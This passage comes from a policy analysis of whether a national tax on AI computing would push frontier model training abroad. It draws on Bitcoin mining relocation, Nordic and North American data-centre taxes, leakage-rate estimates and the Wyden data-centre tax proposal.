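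Some chips are smuggled despite the export rules. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. But an American laboratory with audited accounts and a few large suppliers could hardly rely on smuggled chips. For such a company, export rules mostly determine which countries are realistic choices. Moving training to Japan or Norway is easier than moving it to the Gulf, and China is not a realistic choice.

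The American government might also stop its own companies from building abroad. In November 2026 President Trump said he would block them from doing so or impose a "tremendous tax" on them. Bragg notes that Trump had not yet discussed the idea with his officials, and that only Congress can impose federal taxes. Such a threat still gives a company reason to hesitate before signing a long lease abroad.

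Training abroad also carries a security risk, because anyone who copies the files of a finished model can run it without paying for its training, and 2 terabytes fit on a single disk. A developer therefore has to trust the staff of a foreign data centre and the government that can order them to give access. Export rules may also limit the transfer of these files. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the files of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the Trump administration withdrew it that May. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 would have fallen below the threshold.

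Data law affects training less than inference, because a developer can usually remove personal records from its training data or keep them in the home country. Copyright law can even encourage developers to train abroad. Getty Images sued Stability AI in London but dropped its claim over the training of an image model because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

Grid power is often the hardest limit on a new data centre. A training run that draws 36 MW could fit into an existing industrial site, but one that draws 540 MW needs about as much power as a medium-sized power station produces. Countries that want AI data centres can offer land and tax breaks within months, but new power lines and power stations take much longer.

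### Can developers split a run between countries?

A developer that can't find 32,000 chips at one foreign site could rent 8,000 at each of four, but keeping the sites synchronized would be difficult. In ordinary training, each group of chips processes a different batch of text and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The groups then combine their results before any of them starts the next batch.

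For a model with 1 trillion parameters, each exchange involves about 2 terabytes. If a batch takes 20 seconds, the exchange adds 1.6 seconds over a connection of 10 terabits per second, so the run takes 8 per cent longer. Over a connection of 100 gigabits per second, it adds 160 seconds, and a 90-day run would take more than two years.

Google used fast private connections to train Gemini Ultra across several data centres in 2023. Few other companies own such a network, and renting one across an ocean would be expensive.

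Developers can also exchange results less often. In DiLoCo, a method published by Google DeepMind researchers in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of batches before the sites combine their copies. With an exchange every 500 batches, the slower connection in the example would add less than 2 per cent to the length of the run. But the copies diverge between exchanges, so the model may learn less from the same text.

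The original tests used models with at most 400 million parameters. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used a version of the method to train a model with 10 billion parameters on machines on three continents. That run took about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of 10^26, so it is only weak evidence about frontier models.

Splitting a training run across sites lets a developer use smaller foreign ones, but it doesn't reduce the total chips or power needed. It also adds to the security problem, because each site would normally hold a full copy of the model. A developer with sites in four countries needs chips, power and any necessary export licences in all four at once.

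## What has happened when computing was taxed or restricted in one place?

When China banned Bitcoin mining in 2021, much of the industry moved abroad within about six months. Governments have since taxed data centres, but these taxes are small relative to the cost of AI computing, and there is little sign so far that they have driven AI work away. Chinese companies rent chips abroad that they can't lawfully buy for use in China, which is the clearest evidence that developers will train models far from home.

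### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners run machines that race to guess the answer to a numerical puzzle, and the winner receives new bitcoins. Analysts measure mining by its hashrate, the number of guesses per second. One exahash per second (EH/s) is 10^18 guesses per second.

The Chinese government announced a ban on Bitcoin mining in May 2021. *The Great Mining Migration* (dshr, 2021) puts China's hashrate that month at 70.9 EH/s, or 44 per cent of the world total. According to *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021), the world's hashrate fell by 38 per cent in June. It reached a low of 57 EH/s on 27 June, then recovered to 194 EH/s by 21 December, close to its level before the ban.

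The table gives each country's share of world bitcoin mining. The figures up to April 2021 come from Rauchs's *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus* (2021), and those for January 2022 come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022).

| | September 2019 | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 75.5% | 46% | 0% | 21.1% |
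| United States | 4.1% | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| Kazakhstan | 1.4% | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% |
| Other countries | 19% | 29% | 46.5% | 27.8% |

China's share of mining was already falling before the ban, so the ban can't explain all of the American gain. But it did cause a sudden rush to move machines abroad. *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (2023) describes lorries full of machines crossing the Chinese border and Kazakh mining companies flooded with calls from owners who wanted space. Other owners sold their machines. Conditions for miners in Kazakhstan soon worsened, as power cuts followed and the government raised taxes on miners and pursued unregistered ones.

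China's reported hashrate of zero for August is probably wrong. The figure jumped to 30.5 EH/s in September, and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance doubts that miners could have found or built that much hidden capacity in a month. It thinks many had never stopped, and had used foreign internet connections to disguise their location. The index relies on locations reported by a few mining pools, groups of miners that share their winnings, so miners who disguise their location can easily distort it.

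This makes the leakage rate, L, hard to calculate. If China really had no mining in August, it had lost 70.9 EH/s since May while the rest of the world had gained about 30, so L was about 43 per cent. If China still had the 30.5 EH/s that appeared in September, the rest of the world had gained almost nothing by August, and L was close to zero. By January 2022, China was down by 31 EH/s and the rest of the world was up by 58, so L was about 185 per cent. Relocation alone cannot explain a rate that high. Bitcoin's price had reached a record in November, and miners outside China would have bought more machines anyway.

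Some Bitcoin mining continues in China despite the 2021 ban. Reuters' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* reported in November 2025 that China had 14 per cent of world mining by one tracker's estimate and 15 to 20 per cent by another's. Miners were using cheap electricity that Xinjiang could not send to other regions and spare capacity in data centres that local governments had overbuilt.

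### Why mining is a high estimate for AI

Mining machines are unusually easy to move. Each one works alone, so a miner can install it wherever there is cheap power and an ordinary internet connection. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) points out that even the containers that house the machines are portable. Many Chinese miners already moved their machines from Xinjiang to Sichuan each rainy season for the cheap hydropower, and Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 15 to 61 per cent during the 2020 season. A frontier training run, by contrast, needs tens of thousands of linked chips.

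Bitcoin miners abroad also earn more when others stop, because the network pays out roughly the same number of bitcoins however many machines compete for them. When 38 per cent of the world's hashrate disappeared, each remaining machine could expect to earn about 60 per cent more at the same bitcoin price, once the network had adjusted the mining difficulty. The higher earnings attract new mining until the total recovers. AI has no fixed payout of this kind. If an American laboratory trains less, its rivals may win some of its customers, but they don't automatically earn more from each chip.

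The ban also gave miners a much stronger reason to leave than a levy would. Miners who obeyed it lost all their income from mining in China, whereas a company facing a 5 per cent levy can pay it and stay. Even with that incentive, and with machines that fit in shipping containers, the world's hashrate took about six months to recover.

### Electricity taxes in Sweden and Finland

Sweden made a smaller change to the cost of computing. In January 2017 it cut the electricity tax for data centres from about 32 öre per kilowatt-hour to 0.5 öre, hoping to attract investment. Electricity cost about 30 öre per kilowatt-hour before tax, so the cut roughly halved a data centre's power bill.

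Fewer companies used Sweden's energy tax relief for data centres than the government expected. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Poorly prepared initiative on reduced energy tax for data centres* (2022) counted 80 by 2021, against a forecast of 235. The relief cost just over SEK 1.3 billion in lost tax, and three companies received about 60 per cent of the money.

It is unclear how much new computing the relief brought to Sweden. In *Assessing the welfare effects of electricity tax exemptions in general equilibrium*, Johansson, Kriström and Falck (2023) found that data centres that applied for the relief used 792 gigawatt-hours in 2017, 980 in 2018 and 781 in 2020. The tax agency narrowed the rules in September 2018, which probably explains part of the later fall. Amazon and Microsoft opened Swedish data centres while the relief was in force, but Facebook came to Luleå in 2013, when it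 still had to pay the full tax.

Johansson and colleagues also estimated that a 1 per cent rise in the tax reduces electricity use in the computing sector by between 0.05 and 0.125 per cent. They describe this effect as low, but Sweden's tax rose 65-fold when the relief ended, from 0.6 to 39 öre. Their estimates imply that an increase of that size would reduce electricity use by between 19 and 41 per cent. This forecast is very uncertain because it rests on only 12 annual observations, and the researchers warn that the underlying correlation could be spurious. They also found that companies that received the relief used more electricity than companies that applied and were refused, but the difference was not statistically significant after they adjusted for other differences between the two groups.

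Sweden ended its energy tax relief for data centres on 1 July 2023. The finance ministry's proposal, *Avskaffad avfallsförbränningsskatt och slopad energiskattenedsättning för datorhallar* (Finansdepartementet, 2022), argued that Sweden would need the electricity for new green industries that employ more people, so a data centre moving abroad as a result would have served the government's purpose. The industry association TechSverige warned that the change could seriously damage confidence in Sweden as a place to invest.

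Companies continued to announce large investments. In June 2024 Microsoft said it would spend SEK 33.7 billion over two years on cloud and AI computing in Sweden, and a year later the investment company Brookfield announced plans for up to SEK 95 billion. These announcements count against the prediction that investors would stay away, but they don't prove that the tax had no effect. The AI boom had begun in the meantime, and Sweden might have attracted even more investment without the tax.

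Finland planned a similar change for 1 July 2026. Ashish (2026), in *Finland Removes Data Center Power Tax Breaks*, reports that data centres' electricity tax would rise from about $0.0006 to $0.025 per kWh, raising total electricity costs at a typical site by more than 40 per cent. A 100-megawatt (MW) data centre would pay an extra $21 million a year. In May the trading firm XTX Markets was reviewing a planned investment of more than $1.1 billion in Kajaani, and Google said its expansion in Finland depended on stable rules. The government was preparing a subsidy to replace the tax break, so companies had a reason to complain loudly and to wait before investing. It is too early to tell whether investment has fallen.

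Neighbouring countries compete for the same data centres. Norway restored its electricity tax relief for data centres during the Covid-19 pandemic, cutting the rate from NOK 0.1658 to NOK 0.0048 per kWh. Computer Weekly attributes the decision partly to industry complaints but mainly to the government's need to revive investment.

### Virginia, Alberta and New York

Virginia, the world's largest data-centre hub, began taxing data centres' electricity in 2026 while continuing to exempt their equipment from sales tax. TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers* reports that lawmakers approved a surtax of $0.011 per kWh in late June. The surtax applies to both purchased and self-generated power, lasts two years and can raise at most $600 million a year. The sales-tax exemption, which runs until 2035, costs the state about three times as much.

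Together, the two measures still favour building in Virginia. If a chip costs $25,000 and the sales tax would be 6 per cent, the exemption saves the buyer $1,500, while the surtax on the chip's electricity comes to about $210 over two years. A company that left Virginia for a state with neither measure would lose money. The surtax is therefore a poor test of how data centres respond to a net tax increase, and it is also only a few months old.

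From 31 December 2026, Alberta will charge a 2 per cent levy on computer hardware in grid-connected data centres of 75 MW or more. According to the Western Standard, companies can offset the levy in full against provincial corporate tax, so a sufficiently profitable one would pay nothing extra.

A 75 MW site could hold about 68,000 H100-equivalents, worth $1.7 billion at $25,000 each. If Alberta charges the levy every year, the owner would owe $34 million. At the province's 8 per cent corporate tax rate, it would need $425 million of taxable profit in Alberta to offset all of it. The owner of a site used only for training could find that difficult, because Canada generally divides a company's profit between provinces according to where it pays wages and earns revenue, and a training site has few staff and no customers of its own.

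Companies can also avoid Alberta's levy without leaving the province by building sites of just under 75 MW or generating their own power off the grid. A training run of 10^26 operations needs about 36 MW, so it would fit in a site below the threshold.

So far the evidence from Alberta consists of what companies have said. Todd Coleman, chief executive of the data-centre company eStruxture, said that such measures cause people to pause "for a little bit" (Hemmadi, 2025, *Data centre firms want clarity on Alberta’s ‘surprise’ AI infrastructure levy*). His company had not changed its plans. Alberta's grid operator was also rationing power for large projects, which will make it hard to attribute any later fall in construction to the levy.

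New York has paused permits for large data centres, but the pause is too recent to judge. It stops new sites without giving companies a reason to move existing ones, so any effect will be on where they build next. The closest precedent is Singapore, which stopped approving new data centres from 2019 to 2022. The neighbouring Malaysian state of Johor then became one of the fastest-growing data-centre markets in Asia, though it also had cheaper land and more power.

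### What these taxes would cost an AI developer

The table compares the new charges with the cost of renting an AI chip, which is about $15,000 a year at the lower estimate used earlier. The figures are for an H100-equivalent chip, assumed to draw 1.1 kilowatts all year and cost $25,000 to buy.

| Measure | Extra cost per chip per year | Share of annual rent |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden, end of relief | $360 | 2.4% |
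| Finland, end of relief | $235 | 1.6% |
| Virginia, surtax | $106 | 0.7% |
| Alberta, levy before any credit | $500 | 3.3% |

Bitcoin miners are much more sensitive to electricity taxes than operators of AI chips. An analyst quoted by Cryptonewz (2023) expected the end of Sweden's tax relief to bring miners' total energy cost to $0.093 per kWh, which implies a rise of almost 60 per cent. The same tax adds less than 3 per cent to the cost of buying and running an AI chip, because most of that cost is the purchase price.

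The difference helps explain why data-centre owners object more strongly than readers might expect from the table. A company that rents out only the building and its power connection earns about $200 million a year from a 100 MW site. If it had to absorb Finland's extra $21 million, that would take about a tenth of its revenue.

Companies that can move computing work between sites already face differences in electricity prices larger than Virginia's surtax, which comes to $11 per megawatt-hour. Pan and colleagues found that hourly wholesale prices in Michigan and Texas differed by an average of $40 per megawatt-hour in July 2025. They also found that moving work to a cheaper region raises electricity prices there, which limits how much is worth moving.

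### Do tax exemptions change where data centres are built?

Many American states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax, and estimates of the effect vary widely. Virginia's legislative auditors estimated in 2019 that 90 per cent of the investment by companies using the state's exemption would not have come without it. In 2018 the economist Timothy Bartik reviewed research on business incentives of all kinds and concluded that they typically change the decisions of 2 to 25 per cent of the companies that receive them.

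Data centres may respond more to taxes than most businesses do, since they need few local workers and can serve customers in other states. Their equipment is also expensive and needs replacing often, so a sales tax on it costs them a lot. Still, 90 per cent is a very high estimate for a state that also has fast networks and a large existing industry.

Simple comparisons between states can mislead because companies have been building data centres almost everywhere. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) count 21.3 gigawatts of new American capacity between 2015 and 2024 in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*. They studied electricity prices, but they describe a problem that also affects studies of tax. Developers may choose states where they expect cheap power or a quick grid connection, so states with many data centres differ from others in more than their policies.

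Suppose two similar states each have 100 MW of data centres, and only one introduces an exemption. Five years later it has 400 MW and its neighbour has 300 MW. Looking only at the first state would credit the exemption with 300 MW of growth, and comparing it with its neighbour would reduce that to 100 MW. Even 100 MW is too high if the exemption drew 50 MW away from the neighbour. Without it, both states would have reached 350 MW, so the exemption moved 50 MW to the first state and added nothing to the national total.

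High estimates for a single state are weak evidence of what a national levy would do, because moving to another state is easier than moving abroad. The same is true of carbon prices that cover only part of a country.

### Chinese developers' computing abroad

In October 2022 the United States barred Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips, and it tightened the rules a year later. The rules mainly controlled where sellers could send chips, so Chinese developers could still lawfully rent the same kinds of chip in other countries and use them over a network. Several large companies have trained models this way in data centres in South-East Asia.

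This is good evidence that a developer can train a model in a country where it has neither its headquarters nor most of its engineers, but weaker evidence of how developers would respond to a tax. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips at home, so they had much more to gain from going abroad than a company facing a levy of a few per cent. Many also continued to train at home on older or Chinese-made chips. Their access to chips abroad also depends on American policy, and members of Congress have proposed extending the export rules to remote use.

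## What would a compute levy in one country displace?

No country has yet put a heavy tax on AI computing, so any estimate has to rely on costs and comparisons. A 3 per cent levy would probably move almost no frontier training in its first year. Over five years it could change where companies build data centres, and a 30 per cent levy almost certainly would. A small country could lose most of its AI computing. The United States would lose a smaller share, because other countries don't have enough sites with power to host much of its computing.

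### What each kind of levy would push abroad first

A levy on new chips would not apply to the chips a company already owns. The company would keep those running at home, perhaps for longer than it had planned, and install new ones elsewhere. A 30 per cent levy on a $25,000 chip is $7,500, which the buyer could avoid by having the chip delivered to Canada instead of Texas.

A levy on electricity mostly affects computing that earns little for the power it uses. An H100-equivalent uses about 9,600 kilowatt-hours a year, which costs $580 at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in October, or about $24,000 a year. A levy that doubled the price of electricity would add only 2.4 per cent to that rent. Bitcoin miners and owners of old chips would leave long before a frontier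 laboratory did.

A levy on chip-hours covers all use of the chips, so the first work to move abroad would be work that can run anywhere, such as training and experiments. Companies could also reduce the levy on work they keep at home by using fewer, faster chips. A charge of 50 cents an hour adds 18 per cent to the cost of an H100 but only 5 per cent to the cost of a newer chip that rents for $10 an hour. Lawmakers could remove this advantage by charging for operations instead of hours.

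A levy on data-centre receipts applies only when a data centre charges a customer, so a laboratory might avoid it by buying data centres instead of renting them. Faivre and Cen consider this the main weakness of taxing purchases of compute. Governments could also tax a company's use of its own chips, but they would have to charge per unit, since no sale sets a price. Laboratories that continued to rent would have a reason to rent abroad.

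*A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer*, a commentary from the Reason Foundation, an American libertarian think tank, predicts that a compute tax would most likely be based on token counts. Faivre and Cen point out that a tax on the tokens customers use would not cover the training of new models. It would therefore give developers little reason to train abroad.

### The competing predictions

Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, argues that data centres can relocate, unlike land and most workers. He expects an American levy to push training to Canada, the Gulf states or wherever else power is cheap and taxes are lower. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, goes further and predicts that a tax would only send investment elsewhere without slowing AI worldwide, which amounts to a leakage rate of about 100 per cent.

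Faivre and Cen, who are more sympathetic to AI taxes, also warn that companies that can relocate may change where they train and run models unless governments act together. In *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson make a similar point about two plans before Congress, neither of which covers data centres outside the United States.

All these predictions assume that a company can find chips and power abroad for less than the levy would cost, and that no other law prevents the move. None of the four sources tests that assumption with figures.

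Albrecht and the two think tanks also argue that a levy would harm the economy at home. Albrecht's main objection is that compute is an input to other products, such as new drugs and weather forecasts, so taxing it makes them more expensive. But a levy that drove most training abroad could hardly also make it much more expensive. If a developer can train in Canada for 5 per cent more, a 30 per cent American levy raises its training costs by only 5 per cent, and American drug companies can still use the model over a network.

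The lobby group CCIA calculates in *Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (2026) that a 25 per cent tariff on chips and servers would raise the cost of building data centres by 15.6 per cent. It expects companies to cancel, delay beyond 2030 or move abroad about 20 per cent of the construction planned in the United States for 2026 to 2030. The expected share is 10 per cent for large technology companies that pay from their own cash, 40 per cent for independent developers that borrow, and 20 per cent for the rest.

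These percentages are judgements, and the trade association that made them represents companies that would pay the tariff. The total also isn't a leakage rate, because it combines projects that would move with projects that wouldn't happen at all.

The case for expecting training to stay is that power, chips and security rules matter more than tax. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) provides the best evidence for this. It modelled a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries for the Carnegie Endowment and found that how long it takes to get a site running affects its value more than electricity prices or typical tax breaks do.

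However, their estimates of that time give the United States only a small advantage over some rivals. A typical large project takes about 24 months there and 22 in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). In most of the other countries it takes two to three years, but in South Korea it takes 40 months and in Germany 42.

Export rules also limit which countries companies can choose. If President Trump carried out his threat to tax American companies that build data centres abroad, much of the gain from leaving would disappear.

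### One training run in the first year

A training run of 10^26 operations needs about 69 million chip-hours, which cost about $190 million at $2.74 each. The table shows what a developer would gain or lose by renting the same chips abroad, where it would owe no levy.

| Levy on rental cost | Levy owed at home | Gain from moving if foreign chips cost 10% more | Gain from moving if foreign chips cost 50% more |
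|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $6 million | −$13 million | −$89 million |
| 30% | $57 million | $38 million | −$38 million |
| 100% | $190 million | $171 million | $95 million |

With a levy of 3 per cent, the developer stays unless foreign chips cost almost the same as those at home. At 30 per cent, the decision depends on the price abroad. At 100 per cent, moving saves money in both cases. A developer could save about $3 million on electricity by choosing Texas over New York, a small sum by comparison.

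The table leaves out delay, which can cost more than the levy. Anthropic's computing costs imply revenue of about $17 billion between July and September 2026. Suppose a new model raised a company's revenue from that level by 10 per cent, and half of the increase remained after the cost of serving customers. Each day without the model would then cost the company about $9 million. Four days of delay would cancel the $38 million gain in the table, and less than three weeks would cancel the $171 million gain. A laboratory competing for a lead would therefore pay even a heavy levy on one run if moving meant waiting a month for chips.

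A laboratory that already has suitable chips abroad faces no such delay. If the levy covered only training, the laboratory could train abroad and answer customers' queries at home, which would be the computing equivalent of resource shuffling. Both sites would stay full and the world would do as much training as before, but the home country would collect almost nothing. A levy on all computing is harder to avoid this way, because the laboratory would need more chips abroad and could not just reassign work among the ones it had.

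SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose 38 per cent, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. That is more than a 30 per cent levy would add, yet chips available at short notice were sold out. This is good evidence that a 30 per cent levy would not stop most AI computing, but not that the computing would stay in the country, because the shortage was general and customers had little reason to look abroad.

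### If foreign data centres are already full

A company can move within a year only to a data centre that already exists or is about to open. CBRE's *Global Data Center Supply Can’t Keep Up with Demand* (2026) reports that 6.7 per cent of data-centre space worldwide was vacant in early 2026. Available space in the Asia-Pacific region had fallen by nearly half in a year, to 248 MW. In principle, that is enough for six 36 MW training runs, but CBRE adds that large blocks are hard to find in markets such as Singapore.

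Canada and the Gulf have too little capacity to replace much of what the United States is building. Knight Frank's *Data Centres* (2026) forecasts that between 2026 and 2027 working capacity will grow by 192 MW in Toronto and Montreal, 953 MW in the whole Middle East and 12,580 MW in North America. These figures cover data centres of all kinds, and customers have probably already reserved much of the new space. Albrecht's prediction is therefore plausible for a few large training runs but not for most American computing.

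When every foreign site is full, a developer can move abroad only by outbidding a current user. Suppose an American developer takes over 32,000 chips in Toronto, and the Canadian company that was using them rents the chips the American developer gave up in Texas. The amount of computing in each country stays the same.

The Canadian company would agree to this only if the Texas landlord cut its price to make up for the levy. The landlord has good reason to do so, because idle chips earn nothing and running one costs only about 7 cents an hour in electricity. With a 30 per cent levy, it could lower the rent from $2.74 to $2.11 an hour, and the customer would still pay $2.74 in total. So when the computing cannot move elsewhere, it continues, and the levy falls largely on the owners of existing chips. Where a long-term contract fixes the rent, who pays the levy depends on the contract's terms.

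Foreign sites may not stay full. In late November 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden surplus of servers. A few days later, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cited brokers who thought some start-ups had rented too many. If enough of the spare servers are outside the country with the levy, moving training abroad could soon be easier than it was in the spring.

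### Who feels a 3 per cent tax on receipts?

A 3 per cent levy can burden a data-centre operator much more than its customers. Michel (2026), in *Senator Wyden’s AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, shows this with a model data centre that cost $1 billion, takes in $220 million a year and makes a 15 per cent profit before tax, or $33 million. A 3 per cent levy on receipts is $6.6 million, a fifth of that profit.

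The same levy takes a larger share of profit from less profitable operators. At a margin of 10 per cent, it takes 30 per cent. Lautz and colleagues show that a 4 per cent levy on receipts can take from 40 to 200 per cent of profit, which corresponds to margins of 10 and 2 per cent. Existing taxes already take from 24 per cent of the model centre's profit in Charlotte, North Carolina, to 80 per cent in Santa Clara County, California, according to Michel, and the levy would take the rest of the profit in Santa Clara.

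The calculation assumes that the operator can't raise its prices. If all its competitors pay the same levy and its customers have nowhere else to go, it could recover the full $6.6 million by charging about 3 per cent more. It might also be able to deduct the levy from its taxable profit. At the 21 per cent federal rate, that would reduce the net cost to $5.2 million.

A price increase of 3 per cent adds about $6 million to the cost of the training run considered above, which is about 45 minutes of Anthropic's revenue. Paying 3 per cent more for all its computing would cost the company nearly $300 million a quarter, or less than 2 per cent of its revenue.

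Independent operators would therefore be the first to consider sites abroad, which fits the higher percentage that CCIA assigns to them. Since laboratories rent most of their chips, a laboratory could end up training in another country because the companies it rents from had built there, even if the levy had little effect on its own budget.

### The next five years

Over five years, companies have many more chances to move. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that operators replace chips and servers every three to six years, so most of the equipment now in use will need replacing by 2031. Sites that companies begin planning today will also have opened by then.

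The table compares how much value several changes would take from a 100 MW American data centre, worth about $10 billion, over its life. The two levy figures are calculated from the finding that a 5 per cent change in receipts changes the site's value by about 8.5 per cent, assuming the operator pays the whole levy. The other figures are the researchers' own estimates.

| Change | Value lost |
|---|---|
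| 20% tariff on servers, with 60% passed on to the buyer | $172 million |
| Loss of typical state tax breaks | $338 million |
| Doubling of electricity prices | $441 million |
| 3% levy on receipts | About $510 million |
| One-year delay | $550 million |
| 30% levy on receipts | About $5.1 billion |

A 3 per cent levy costs the owner almost as much as a year's delay. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that a year's delay would drop the United States from second to fifth among the ten countries, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India, so the levy could have nearly the same effect. They conclude that tax matters less than speed, but the tax changes they tested for an American site were all smaller than this levy. They also estimate that India's twenty-year tax holiday could save a 100 MW data centre more than half a billion dollars, which is close to the cost of a year's delay.

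A 30 per cent levy would outweigh any of the estimated differences between countries. In peacetime, for instance, the UAE leads the United States by 3.5 per cent of a site's value. A long war in the Gulf would leave it an estimated 7.8 per cent behind, while the levy would cost an American site about half its value.

The levy would also exceed the extra cost of a foreign building, which adds only a few per cent to the total.

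These comparisons probably overstate how many sites would move. Operators would pass some of the levy on to customers, especially while foreign sites were scarce. The model also compares one site in each country, so it doesn't account for how many sites Finland or Canada could power. This omission matters much more for the United States than for a small country.

### How much would a small country and the United States lose?

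The next table shows the effects of a hypothetical 30 per cent levy on all AI computing in one country, five years after it begins. The home reductions and leakage rates are assumptions chosen to show a range, not forecasts. The high home reduction is close to what CCIA's estimate would give if the response grew in proportion to the cost.

| Mobility | Home reduction (assumed) | Leakage rate (assumed) | Increase abroad, as a share of home computing | Net global reduction, as a share of home computing |
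|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 10% | 1% | 9% |
| Middle | 20% | 60% | 12% | 8% |
| High | 40% | 90% | 36% | 4% |

When computing work is highly mobile, the levy reduces computing in the home country four times as much as when mobility is low, but it reduces the world total less than half as much, because some work that would otherwise have stopped continues abroad.

The global effect depends on the country's size. The next table uses Epoch AI's shares of AI compute: 72 per cent for the United States, 10 per cent for China and 18 per cent for the rest. The small country has 1 per cent. The table assumes that no work moves to China.

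| Mobility | Fall in world computing: United States | Extra capacity needed abroad: United States | Fall in world computing: small country | Extra capacity needed abroad: small country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6.5% | 4% | 0.09% | 0.01% |
| Middle | 5.8% | 48% | 0.08% | 0.1% |
| High | 2.9% | 144% | 0.04% | 0.4% |

If the United States imposed the levy and mobility was high, the other countries would need almost two and a half times the capacity they would otherwise have. They are unlikely to find that much extra power within five years, so the low and middle cases are more realistic for the United States. If the small country imposed the levy, the rest of the world would need only 0.4 per cent more capacity even with high mobility, so the small country's result would probably be near the high case.

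The chip market is another reason to expect more leakage from a small country. When one country buys fewer chips, their price falls and buyers elsewhere take some of them, just as unused European coal becomes cheaper for other countries. The earlier formula for the fuel market, L = (f × d) / (f × d + s), applies here too, where f is now the share of chips that go to other countries, and d and s measure how strongly foreign demand and chipmakers' supply respond to the price. Suppose d is 1 and s is 0.5. If we leave out China because of the export rules, f is 18 per cent for an American levy and 89 per cent for the small country's. L is then 26 per cent for the United States and 64 per cent for the small country.

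If chip factories sell everything they can make, s is zero and L is 100 per cent for both. A levy would then change where the chips went without changing the world's total. The chips can go abroad only if foreign buyers have the electricity to run them. If they don't, the price falls until buyers in the taxing country take the chips. The amount an American levy displaces therefore depends largely on whether chips or electricity are scarcer in the rest of the world.

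A small country's levy could not noticeably slow AI development. If the country had 1 per cent of the world's computing, a 10 per cent cut would reduce the world total by a tenth of 1 per cent, even with no leakage. The levy might still free electricity for other users at home, as Sweden's government wanted when it ended its tax relief for data centres.

These rates cover all AI computing, and the rate for frontier training could be much higher. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that leading laboratories use less than half of the world's AI compute, so a general levy would mostly cover other companies' work. A single frontier run fits within 36 MW of capacity, and its developer can outbid almost anyone for an available site. An American levy could therefore have a leakage rate of 20 per cent overall while most of the affected frontier runs moved abroad. Legislators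 worried about the most powerful models would need to track the leakage rate for frontier training.

### Which countries would gain, and how do they oversee AI?

Announced projects give some idea of where American computing would go. Europe 2031 lists sites totalling 5 gigawatts (GW) in the UAE, 5 GW in India, 4 GW in South Korea, 3.6 GW in Canada, 3.5 GW in Saudi Arabia and 2.5 GW in Brazil. ITIF also names Brazil and Mexico as newly popular with investors. But Knight Frank puts the working capacity of all of South America at 1.175 GW in 2026, less than a tenth of what North America will add in the following year.

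If a small European country imposed the levy, its neighbours and the United States would likely gain. A data centre could move from Finland to Sweden or Norway and keep its cool climate and access to northern European customers. A developer that wanted 100,000 chips quickly would probably find them in Texas.

Some of these moves would weaken oversight. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe regulatory processes in the Gulf as "swift or nonexistent" and warn that governments there want to use AI for surveillance. Data centres there are also exposed to attack. In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain.

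EU law places extra safety duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the run considered here. These duties apply to any developer that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it trained the model. A company that already offers such models there would therefore have these duties before moving its training to the EU, and would keep them if it moved training from Texas to Abu Dhabi instead.

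The home government would lose physical control of the chips. It can send inspectors to a data centre in Texas or order the operator to stop a training run, but in Abu Dhabi it would need the UAE government's help. The leakage rate counts a run that moves to Finland the same as one that moves to Abu Dhabi, although a government worried about dangerous models would have good reason to prefer Finland.

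## Could a compute levy follow the activity abroad?

A levy can follow AI computing abroad if it attaches to something the developer can't easily move, such as its nationality, its customers or its supply of chips. A tax on AI services sold to a country's customers is hard to escape by moving a data centre, but it puts little pressure on training, which may earn nothing for months or years. Levies that reach training directly need reliable figures from foreign data centres or other governments' help.

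### The Wyden proposal stops at the border

In August 2026 Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the US Senate's tax-writing Finance Committee, released a white paper by the committee's Democratic staff, *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers*. It proposes taxing operators a low single-digit percentage of the gross receipts of their American data centres. The tax would exempt small local operators and companies' small in-house IT departments. For all but the largest companies, it would also fall in proportion to equipment installed before 2024.

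The white paper proposes a deemed minimum to reach companies that train models in their own data centres and so have no receipts to tax. For the largest companies, the tax authority would add part of the cost of the buildings and equipment to the year's rent, wages and electricity, then add a profit margin. The company would pay tax on this figure or on its actual receipts, whichever was higher.

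Suppose a laboratory uses a $1 billion data centre only for training. If the authority adds a fifth of that cost to $50 million of running costs each year, then applies a 15 per cent margin, the deemed annual receipts are $287.5 million. At a rate of 3 per cent, the laboratory owes about $8.6 million a year, although it has sold nothing.

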